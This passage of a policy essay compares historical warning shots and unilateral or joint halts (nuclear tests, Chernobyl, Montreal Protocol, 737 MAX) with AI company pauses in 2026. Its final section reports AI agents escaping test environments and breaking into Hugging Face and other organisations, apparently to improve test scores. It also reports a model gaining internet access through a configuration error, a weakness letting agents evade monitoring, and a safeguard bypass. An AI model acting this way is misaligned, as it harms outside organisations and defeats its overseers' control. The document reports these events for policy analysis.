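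The negotiators also postponed the detailed rules for sharing samples of dangerous viruses. Such samples help companies develop vaccines, and many poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of the vaccines in return. A duty to share this information was hard to negotiate because it was valuable.

### What the rivals gave up

The table measures time from the event that most clearly prompted each agreement. For the moratorium, that is the 1954 test accident.

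| Event | Result | Time taken | Main duty | What states gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from weapons tests | Test moratorium, 1958–61 | More than 4 years | Abstain | All tests, for nearly 3 years |
| Cuban missile crisis | Hotline, 1963 | 8 months | Maintain a link | No weapon or programme |
| Cuban missile crisis | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 9 months | Abstain | Tests above ground and under water |
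| Three Mile Island | No treaty | – | None | Nothing |
| Chernobyl | Two conventions, 1986 | 5 months | Inform and assist | No reactors |
| Fukushima | Action plan, 2011 | 6 months | None that bind | No reactors |
| Ozone hole | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | More than 2 years | Abstain | Part of CFC production, later nearly all |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic agreement, 2025 | More than 5 years | Prepare, inform and share | Little control over national policy |

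Three of the eight results in this table include a duty to abstain. Agreements with such a duty do not always take longer to reach than those without one. The hotline and the test ban came within weeks of each other after the same crisis, while the pandemic agreement took years even though it banned nothing. But governments had already spent almost five years negotiating a test ban, so the nine months from crisis to treaty understate how hard it was to reach.

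As the last column shows, the two bans that lasted left states another way to get most of what they wanted, through underground tests or substitute chemicals. Only the moratorium stopped a valued military activity completely, and it collapsed. None of these agreements made rivals immediately switch off something their people relied on.

### Five proposed conditions

One comparison of warning shots, written with AI policy in mind, suggests that they are more likely to lead to international agreements when five conditions are met.

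- An existing institution has the expertise to draft an agreement and enough trust to bring rivals together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The political interests of the main countries point the same way.
- A workable solution is available.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The IAEA already existed, the fallout clearly came from a Soviet reactor, it crossed many borders, the Soviet government was becoming more open, and the 1984 guidelines provided a draft. The harm from Three Mile Island did not cross a border, so foreign governments had little reason to demand a treaty. These two cases fit the proposal well, but the others fit less well, as the rough ratings in the next table show.

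| Result | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Shared interests | Solution ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Hotline | Partly | Partly | Danger only | Yes | Yes |
| Partial test ban | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| No treaty after Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Chernobyl conventions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
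| Fukushima action plan | Yes | Yes | Limited | Partly | Partly |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic agreement | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a poor example of an agreement made after a disaster, because the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments without causing the war they feared. The shared danger was enough to bring them to an agreement. A near miss with AI that both rival governments understood might also lead to an agreement before many people had died.

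Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled whether CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, although the treaty is usually cited as an example of clear science leading to action. They knew enough to think CFCs were dangerous, and they had a solution they could afford. An investigation into an AI disaster might therefore support an agreement even if it left some doubt about why the system failed.

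COVID-19 poses a different problem for the proposal. Most countries reached an agreement even though the cause remained in dispute and the main powers were at odds. The agreement was late and weak, and one of the two main rivals stayed out. The five conditions may therefore be better at predicting how strong an agreement will be and who will join it than whether there will be one.

Fukushima shows that a severe accident and an experienced institution aren't enough to produce a new treaty. It also shows that counting treaties can mislead, because a country that already has a good notification agreement doesn't need to sign another one after the next accident.

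The evidence is too thin to show which conditions matter most. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, but there are only eight results here, two of them from the same crisis. The cases are also well known and often come up in debates about AI. A fairer sample would include crises that governments forgot and events such as the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. Someone who knows that two countries reached an agreement will also tend to conclude that their interests were aligned, so the condition of aligned interests is partly a description of the result.

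At present, AI would meet some of the conditions poorly. It has no equivalent of the IAEA, which has decades of technical experience and the trust of both the United States and China. Finding the cause of a failure could also be harder than tracing fallout. If the hospital agents ordered wrong doses, the fault might lie in the model, the software around it or the hospital's instructions, or a hacker might have caused it.

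### Why duties to inform are easier to accept

A state that warns its rival about an accident can usually keep the technology involved, so it loses little, either in absolute terms or relative to its rival. Suppose two countries both use hospital agents, and each could avert 10 units of harm if the other promptly warned it of faults. A country that sends warnings loses 1 unit, mainly through embarrassment. The table shows how much better or worse off each country would be than if both stayed silent, with the country's own result first.

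| | Rival warns | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Country warns | 9, 9 | −1, 10 |
| Country stays silent | 10, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does best by staying silent while its rival sends warnings. The Soviet delay in 1986 showed that states feel this temptation. But a penalty slightly larger than 1 would remove it, and foreign anger once neighbours discovered the accident might be enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma over withdrawing the agents, the penalty had to exceed 30. A country that keeps its promise while its rival cheats also loses only 1 in this case, rather than 30.

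Another possible explanation for the pattern is that governments agreed to communicate because slow communication was part of what had just gone wrong, both in Cuba and after Chernobyl. This must be part of the answer, but governments also faced other problems after Chernobyl. Another IAEA meeting record shows that Belgium, 2,000 km from the reactor, complained about the lack of organised information exchange, poor cooperation on food standards and the lack of common safety criteria for all nuclear plants. The notification convention dealt only with the first of these. West European governments had also lost hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly through contaminated food, and the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation. Governments had several problems to choose from and began with the one that required the smallest concessions.

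But countries sometimes lose a lot by sharing information. If the sender of a warning lost 15 instead of 1, both countries would be worse off by 5 under the agreement, and neither would want it. Khrushchev feared inspectors, for example. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that inspections might have exposed how far the Soviet Union had exaggerated its number of deliverable nuclear weapons. States seem to have excluded weapons accidents from the 1986 convention for a similar reason.

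The risk of reporting an AI failure would depend on how much the report disclosed. A government would reveal little by warning others that agents using a certain model had started ordering wrong doses. A full account of how somebody broke the model's safeguards would be more dangerous, because a rival or a criminal could use the same method elsewhere. Rivals might therefore agree to report incidents long before they agreed to explain them.

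### The strongest counterexample

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a frightening discovery can lead to a lasting obligation to give something up. CFCs were profitable and widely used around the world, and governments agreed to phase them out rather than only report on them. The nuclear test moratorium required military rivals to give up more, but it followed no single crisis and lasted less than three years.

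Several things made it easier for countries to give up CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, a leading American producer, had developed substitutes and stopped opposing regulation. Countries could start with modest cuts and strengthen them later. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which made it less attractive to stay out and sell CFCs to everyone else. Members later added a fund that helped developing countries pay for the change. The substitutes reduced each country's absolute loss from giving up CFCs, and the trade rules reduced its loss relative to countries that stayed out.

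The Montreal Protocol worked gradually. It limited the production and trade of CFCs, but most owners could keep an old refrigerator until they replaced it.

The counterexample is therefore more encouraging for some uses of AI than for others. If a safer model could do the same work in hospitals, rivals might agree to replace the faulty agents over a few months, especially if hospitals that kept them lost access to foreign software and equipment. But the agents could harm many more patients during those months, and an immediate joint shutdown has no close precedent here. Agreement on the most advanced AI research would be harder still, because a substitute would have to give a country most of the same military and economic power with much less danger, and no one has shown that such a substitute exists.

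## Countries and companies that stopped alone

Several governments and at least one company have stopped first and left their rivals free to continue. These cases count against the strong form of the claim, that rivalry prevents states from stopping alone, although the bans that followed earlier crises were joint, which fits it. The military cases are a harder test because rivals had more to gain, but the civilian cases are more like switching off AI in a hospital.

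### Biological weapons, 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He hoped other countries would follow but did not wait for them. Over the next three years, the country destroyed its entire stockpile and limited its research to defences. This was a withdrawal, since the weapons already existed.

No accident with biological weapons prompted Nixon's decision to give them up. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points to anger over American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and over open-air tests of a nerve agent. Nixon's scientific advisers also considered biological weapons slow, unreliable and of little use on a battlefield. The United States kept its chemical weapons and could still retaliate with nuclear ones.

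The Soviet Union responded in contradictory ways. Its diplomats dropped their objection to a separate ban on biological weapons, and the two superpowers agreed on a treaty that countries signed in April 1972. But at the end of 1971, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their offensive programme. That programme violated the treaty from the time it came into force in 1975. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the Soviet decision as essentially the opposite of Nixon's.

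The Soviet Union therefore did build up a weapon that the United States had abandoned, but its leaders may not have known that the United States had stopped. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports on a history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who found that American intelligence had spread false stories of a secret American programme after 1969. Soviet officials apparently increased their production of anthrax weapons because they believed the stories. If so, part of the expansion was a response to imagined cheating, and that part is weak evidence of what a rival does when it knows the other side has stopped.

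The United States also tried to prove it had stopped, and even invited the Soviet health minister to a converted weapons facility. A senior Russian scholar later said that the Soviet military would not have believed any proof. The treaty didn't help, because the superpowers had removed the on-site checks that the original British draft included.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–87

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, initially until the end of the year. Unlike Khrushchev in 1958, he had no matching commitment from the United States. He extended the moratorium several times, once in a speech about the Chernobyl accident, and kept to it until the United States tested a weapon in February 1987.

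The United States carried out more than 20 tests in those 19 months. American officials cited the difficulty of checking Soviet compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. Bidgood and Revill describe other reasons. The United States was halfway through modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet Union had slowed its own modernisation and, some American officials thought, had rushed through a series of tests just before its moratorium. Reagan told reporters that joining would stop the United States from catching up. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back American work on missile defence. Others remembered how the Soviet Union had ended the earlier moratorium in 1961.

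Soviet leaders were willing to accept the disadvantage only for a limited time. In a secret Central Committee document from December 1986, which the Wilson Center (1986) published in translation, officials counted 23 American tests but still credited the moratorium with "great importance in political terms". Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), who drafted the proposal, wanted to announce that Soviet tests would resume after the first American test of 1987. The public statement, which the Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted, said that the Soviet Union "cannot show unilateral restraint indefinitely".

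Gorbachev acted alone despite rivalry, but rivalry largely determined when he gave up. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim.

Although the moratorium produced no new limit while it lasted, Bidgood and Revill think it helped to revive talks on testing. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. In 1990 they ratified two older treaties limiting underground tests.

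### The nuclear reductions of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He intended to do this whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar measures, including the elimination of nuclear artillery shells and mines.

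Koch (2018) reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Some of that fall began before Bush announced the initiatives, so they did not cause all of it. The two countries never put the cuts in tactical weapons into a treaty.

Bush cut American nuclear weapons a month after a failed coup in Moscow had made him worry about who controlled the Soviet ones. The American cuts helped make Soviet weapons safer only by making it easier for Gorbachev to cut too. This effect is missing from any model in which both sides choose once and at the same time.

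The trust game between the two hospital systems illustrates this effect. A country that had to decide at the same time as its rival needed to be 94% sure that the rival would withdraw. A country that can withdraw first, and be seen to do so, needs less confidence. If both would otherwise continue, it gains 60 if the rival follows and loses 85 if not, so it should go first if it is at least 59% sure that the rival will follow. If it could find out in a tenth of the time whether the rival had followed, and switch its agents back on if not, it would risk only about 8.5 and would need to be only about 12% sure.

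In the prisoner's dilemma, stopping first does not by itself get the rival to stop, because the rival still does better by continuing. The Reagan administration seems to have seen nuclear testing this way. Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

Bidgood and Revill suggest why the 1991 initiative succeeded where the 1985 one had failed. Relations were much warmer, and Bush telephoned Gorbachev before going on television. Both countries had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces. The Soviet Union was also short of money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save 11 billion roubles. These are only hypotheses, since the study compares three cases, all of them American or Soviet. But if states that have largely finished building up are more likely to match each other's restraint, an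 AI pause today looks more like the 1985 initiative, because the United States and China are both still building quickly and one of them is ahead.

### Nuclear reactors in Germany and Italy

In late 2010 Germany's 17 reactors supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years. Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same government took the seven oldest offline, and an eighth that was already out of service stayed shut. None of the eight ran again. That summer, parliament voted to close the other nine by the end of 2022.

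Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had agreed in 2002 on a slower exit from nuclear power, so Merkel was partly returning to an old plan. Still, she withdrew a working technology after a disaster in another country, without asking other countries to do the same. Coal, imports and a growing supply of wind and solar power replaced the nuclear power. The change cost some money and added some air pollution.

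Few countries followed, and most that had reactors kept them. Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors when they closed. China paused approvals of new reactors until late 2012, then went on building.

Closing nuclear reactors gave Germany's rivals no military advantage, but it left the country with fewer alternatives when Russia cut its gas supplies in 2022. In response, the government kept the last three reactors running until April 2023, three and a half months past the deadline, and then closed them.

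Italy had much less to lose, since nuclear power supplied less than 5% of its electricity when voters turned against it in referendums in November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl. The government had permanently closed the last plants by 1990. Italy came to import much of its electricity, some of it from French reactors, so France gained a customer. Stopping alone also removed only part of the risk, because an accident across the border could still harm Italians.

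### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier. On March 11, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the model, although they had nearly 100 of them, more than any other country's airlines. The European Union followed on March 12. American regulators said that day that they saw no basis for grounding the plane, but they grounded it on March 13 after new evidence linked the two crashes.

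China's decision is weaker evidence against the strong form than it first appears. The plane was American, and the two countries were in a trade war, so much of the commercial loss fell on a rival. A country that withdraws a foreign AI system might be in the same position, because a rival's company would lose the sales even though the country's own hospitals would suffer.

The United States had more reason to hesitate, because the MAX was the best-selling product of its largest aircraft maker, Boeing, whose main competitor, Airbus, is European. It still grounded the plane on March 13 and did not let it fly again for 20 months. But most other countries with the plane had stopped flying it before the United States acted. Continuing alone would have saved Boeing little and would have exposed American passengers to a danger that others had judged unacceptable.

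Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries that year, but it could not take all of Boeing's customers because its factories already had orders for years ahead. Airlines that could not wait used older planes or cancelled flights. Customers of an AI company can often switch to a competitor within days, so an AI developer that made a similar withdrawal could lose its market much faster.

### ChatGPT in Italy and Cruise's robotaxis, 2023

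At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected to how the company collected personal data and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. No other European country imposed a similar block, though European regulators set up a joint task force.

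Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 was a unilateral withdrawal of AI already in use, but it is a poor test of whether rivalry between states would prevent one. ChatGPT was only four months old, and few Italian institutions depended on it. Users could switch to Microsoft's chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, or disguise their location to keep using ChatGPT. The data protection authority that ordered the suspension was responsible for enforcing privacy law and had no duty to weigh Italy's position against China's.

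Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is a better example of what a firm can lose. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because regulators believed the company had not been open with them about the dragging. Two days later, Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars everywhere else in the country.

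Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its cars on the road. By late 2024 Waymo was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week, while Cruise had still not resumed a driverless service for the public. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business and gave increasing competition as one reason. The suspension alone may not have ruined Cruise, however, because Waymo had been a strong competitor before the accident and Cruise had also lost its regulators' trust and a great deal of money.

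Waymo also had little reason to stop, because regulators blamed Cruise's car and conduct rather than robotaxis in general. After an AI disaster, a competitor would probably try to draw the same distinction.

### Whether states give up only what they do not need

A defender of the strong form could reply that these governments gave up things they didn't really need. Nixon's advisers told him that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. In 1991 Soviet officials considered scrapping all their nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused, and the Soviet Union gave up only what its leaders could do without.

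However, people disagreed at the time about which weapons were needed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the American programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded. The Soviet leadership evidently thought such weapons were very valuable. In 1991 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and his staff considered some of the tactical weapons essential for reassuring allies. These weapons look useless now partly because the people who wanted to keep them lost the argument.

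The objection also risks becoming circular. If giving up a technology proves that a state did not need it, no case could count against the objection. A fairer test is how the government treated the technology shortly before stopping. By this test, Germany counts against the objection, because Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before closing some of them.

The strong form is therefore false as a general rule, even where a rival could exploit the halt, as with biological weapons and nuclear tests. But a narrower claim is consistent with these cases, because no state in them permanently gave up, on its own, something it expected to decide a contest with its rival. Gorbachev came closest, but his halt to nuclear testing lasted only 19 months.

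### Strategic value, substitutes and ease of reversal

The table compares the cases on three factors that might explain how far a state or company is willing to go alone. The ratings are rough, and those for strategic value are based on views at the time.

| Case | Strategic value | Substitutes | Ease of reversal | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Slow | Soviet Union signed a ban but secretly expanded |
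| Soviet nuclear tests | High | Few for new designs | Easy | United States kept testing |
| US tactical nuclear weapons | Disputed | Conventional and strategic nuclear weapons | Slow once destroyed | Soviet Union made similar cuts |
| German reactors | Low militarily, high economically | Coal, imports, renewables | Hard after closure | Most countries kept theirs |
| Italian reactors | Low | Imports, fossil fuels | Hard after closure | Most countries kept theirs |
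| Boeing 737 MAX | Low militarily, high for Boeing | Other aircraft | Easy once repaired | Nearly all countries grounded it |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Low | Other chatbots | Easy | No other European country blocked it |
| Cruise's robotaxis | High for the company | Human drivers, Waymo | Easy technically, hard commercially | Waymo continued |

Whether a stop lasts seems to depend most on whether there is a substitute for what was given up. The United States could abandon biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and Germany could close its reactors because it had other power stations. The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing ended, and at the time there was no good substitute for testing new designs.

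If a government can quickly restart what it stopped, it risks less and should be more willing to go first, but its rival has less reason to believe that the stop will last. Bidgood and Revill therefore advise states to choose measures that involve sacrifice and are hard to undo if they want others to follow. The Reagan administration distrusted Gorbachev's moratorium partly because he could end it at any time.

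If AI agents were ordering wrong doses in hospitals, withdrawing them would be most like grounding the 737 MAX. The agents would have little military value, the danger would be visible, and the government could restore them once engineers had fixed the fault. But the comparison holds only if hospitals have another way to do the agents' work. In March 2019, fewer than 400 of the world's more than 20,000 airliners were MAX planes, so airlines could mostly manage without them. Withdrawing the agents would be more like grounding every airliner if all hospitals used the same ones and had dismissed the staff who could work without them.

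Germany's nuclear phase-out is a better comparison for a society that depends so heavily on AI. Germany closed some reactors at once and took 12 years to close the rest while it built up other sources of power. A government could similarly shut off the most dangerous agents first and keep others until hospitals had retrained staff or found safer software. The delay would leave patients exposed to the remaining agents, but it would result from dependence on AI rather than rivalry between states.

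AI for military use or for AI research is closer to the nuclear tests that Gorbachev suspended, because it has high strategic value and no obvious substitute. A government might still stop alone for a few months, especially if it could restart quickly, but the Soviet experience suggests that it would resume before long unless its rival also stopped.

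## What AI companies and governments did after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies whose systems had broken into other organisations' computers had to decide whether to stop some of their work while competitors carried on. Several did, usually for a few weeks, and almost all of them paused only the training, testing or release of models. The one major withdrawal came in June, before the companies had disclosed any of the break-ins.

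### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in a closed environment. AI agents running on these models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to improve their test results. Hugging Face discovered and contained the break-in days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

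At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Meta and Google also disclosed unauthorised intrusions by their AI systems. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

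These events were warning shots, but unlike in the hospital example, the agents in the best-documented cases escaped while their developers were training or testing them. A company could therefore deal with the immediate danger by stopping the tests, without switching off a service that the public relied on.

### Who stopped, and for how long

The table lists the main stops by American companies up to December 5, 2026. Only the June suspension is known to have taken a service away from customers.

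| Who | What stopped | How long | Reason for stopping | Reason for resuming | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, because of a US order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 to July 1 | Fear that users could bypass safeguards | Anthropic's promises to the government | Kept similar models running |
| OpenAI | Some training of new models | Two weeks in August, longer for the largest run | Hugging Face breach | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
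| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its own intrusions | Stronger safeguards | OpenAI paused separately |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | No known match |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | A model's access to the internet | Security overhaul | No known match |
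| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Failures in internal safety tests | None given | No known match |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Need for better security and alignment | Still on hold | OpenAI proposed limits but no matching delay |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic described its own measures that month in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both companies largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think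 tank.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it covered training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with access to tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents search for other ways out. The agents found several previously unknown flaws.

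Outsiders had a limited basis for judging whether OpenAI restarted too early. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year. They found problems, including a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the problems that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

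OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited his company's delay of a Muse model while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. This is the only pause by a company in the table that did not follow an incident or a failed test. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that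 the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presented the delay as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

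No company is known to have made its pause conditional on a rival's. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer, but each was responding to its own incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding separately.

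### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June suspension is the closest any government came to withdrawing a widely used AI system. The Commerce Department's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. It gave Anthropic less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government had acted on a report from Amazon, which had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

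According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department used an "is informed" notice, which lets it tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The order depended on treating a foreigner's use of the models as an export. If the foreigner is in the United States, the use counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology, such as handing over source code. But people who use Fable 5 receive its answers and never its parameters. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that a rival might copy the model through distillation. However, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's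 machine-readable code does not count as an export under the rules, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review therefore considers the order's legal basis novel and uncertain.

A company challenged the order in court on June 23. The government lifted the order a week later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) lists these terms.

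Export law let the government keep foreigners away from a model, but officials in the hospital example would need some other power to switch off faulty agents that were harming patients in the United States. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Without such a power, a government might fail to withdraw a dangerous system even if it had no rival.

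The suspension shows that the government was willing to impose large losses on a leading American company while its competitors carried on. Anthropic complained that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without any bypass. But the United States as a whole lost less, because customers could use OpenAI's models or Anthropic's older ones. Anthropic had also published its safety report on the two models only three days before the order, so few customers can have depended on them for long.

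The order may also have had a political motive. Anthropic had fallen out with the government earlier in the year by refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports. No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the order.

### Why companies said they could not stop alone

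In February 2026, before any of these events, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. Under the new version of the policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the clearest written example of the argument's first premise leading a company to weaken a commitment.

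On June 4, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a joint pause, in which major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, would stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check. Pigman, in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, quotes the company's co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic thought that one laboratory would achieve much less by pausing alone, because it would fall behind technically and commercially while its competitors kept advancing. It would therefore not achieve its wider safety aims.

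More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar argument in late July in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics accused them of trying to shape regulation in their own favour, being naive about China and asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

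By September some AI company leaders were speaking more directly about the need to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer" (reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In his essay that month, Amodei called for slower progress and warned that misaligned agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. But he set a limit, arguing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

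These companies said they could not stop alone and then did so several times, but the stops they made and the one they ruled out were meant to reduce different dangers. When OpenAI's own agents are escaping from its tests, OpenAI can prevent nearly all of that harm by stopping the tests, so its s is close to 1 in the rule for stopping alone, s × H > A + R. But if the danger is that some company will build a superintelligence it can't control, one company's pause may prevent very little.

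Suppose another two weeks of testing would cause 20 units of harm, while by pausing OpenAI would lose 5 units in work and 5 in ground lost to rivals. A pause would prevent 20 units of harm and lose the company 10, so it should pause whatever its rivals do. Now suppose uncontrolled superintelligence threatens 1,000 units of harm, and a company that stopped alone for a year would avert 1% of it but lose 50 units in work and 100 in ground lost to rivals. It would prevent 10 units of harm and lose 150. If all the companies stopped together and averted the whole danger, each would lose only the 50 in work. A company could therefore reasonably pause for two weeks after a breach and still say it needs an agreement before stopping for a year.

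The November delay fits this explanation less well, because there had been no breach. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China. For a pause of this length, Anthropic's domestic competitors are a bigger problem than its Chinese ones, and an American law, which Amodei has asked for, could bind all the domestic ones at once.

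### The American government's reply

The Trump administration rejected calls to slow down and gave China as its main reason. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on September 8. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". These remarks combine the argument's first three premises.

The Center for American Progress points out that Bessent's reasoning depends on China's refusal to cooperate, so evidence of Chinese restraint might change his view. But Trump has objected to restraint in more general terms. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At a summit in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but wanted to manage its bad elements carefully, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

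In its speeches, the government refused to slow down for fear of China, but for some weeks it held back American models. It suspended Anthropic's two models and asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it only to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed. The Center for American Progress describes these measures as a secret licensing system in all but name, and notes that it exempted Chinese open-weight models.

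A long enough pause could let China take the lead in AI. Except for its largest run, OpenAI's two training pauses lasted less than a month in total, so they could not have used up an American lead of six or seven months. ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models and methods. When American companies delay releasing new models, Chinese companies have to wait longer to learn from them. But a delay protects the lead less if American companies stop developing models, because Chinese companies can catch up with the models already on the market.

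Politicians might not allow a pause even if their country had a comfortable lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, none had a clear answer, and judging by the policies they supported, they seemed to think a larger lead was always better. If so, a government could always find a reason to postpone slowing down, which would support the third premise.

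### How China reacted

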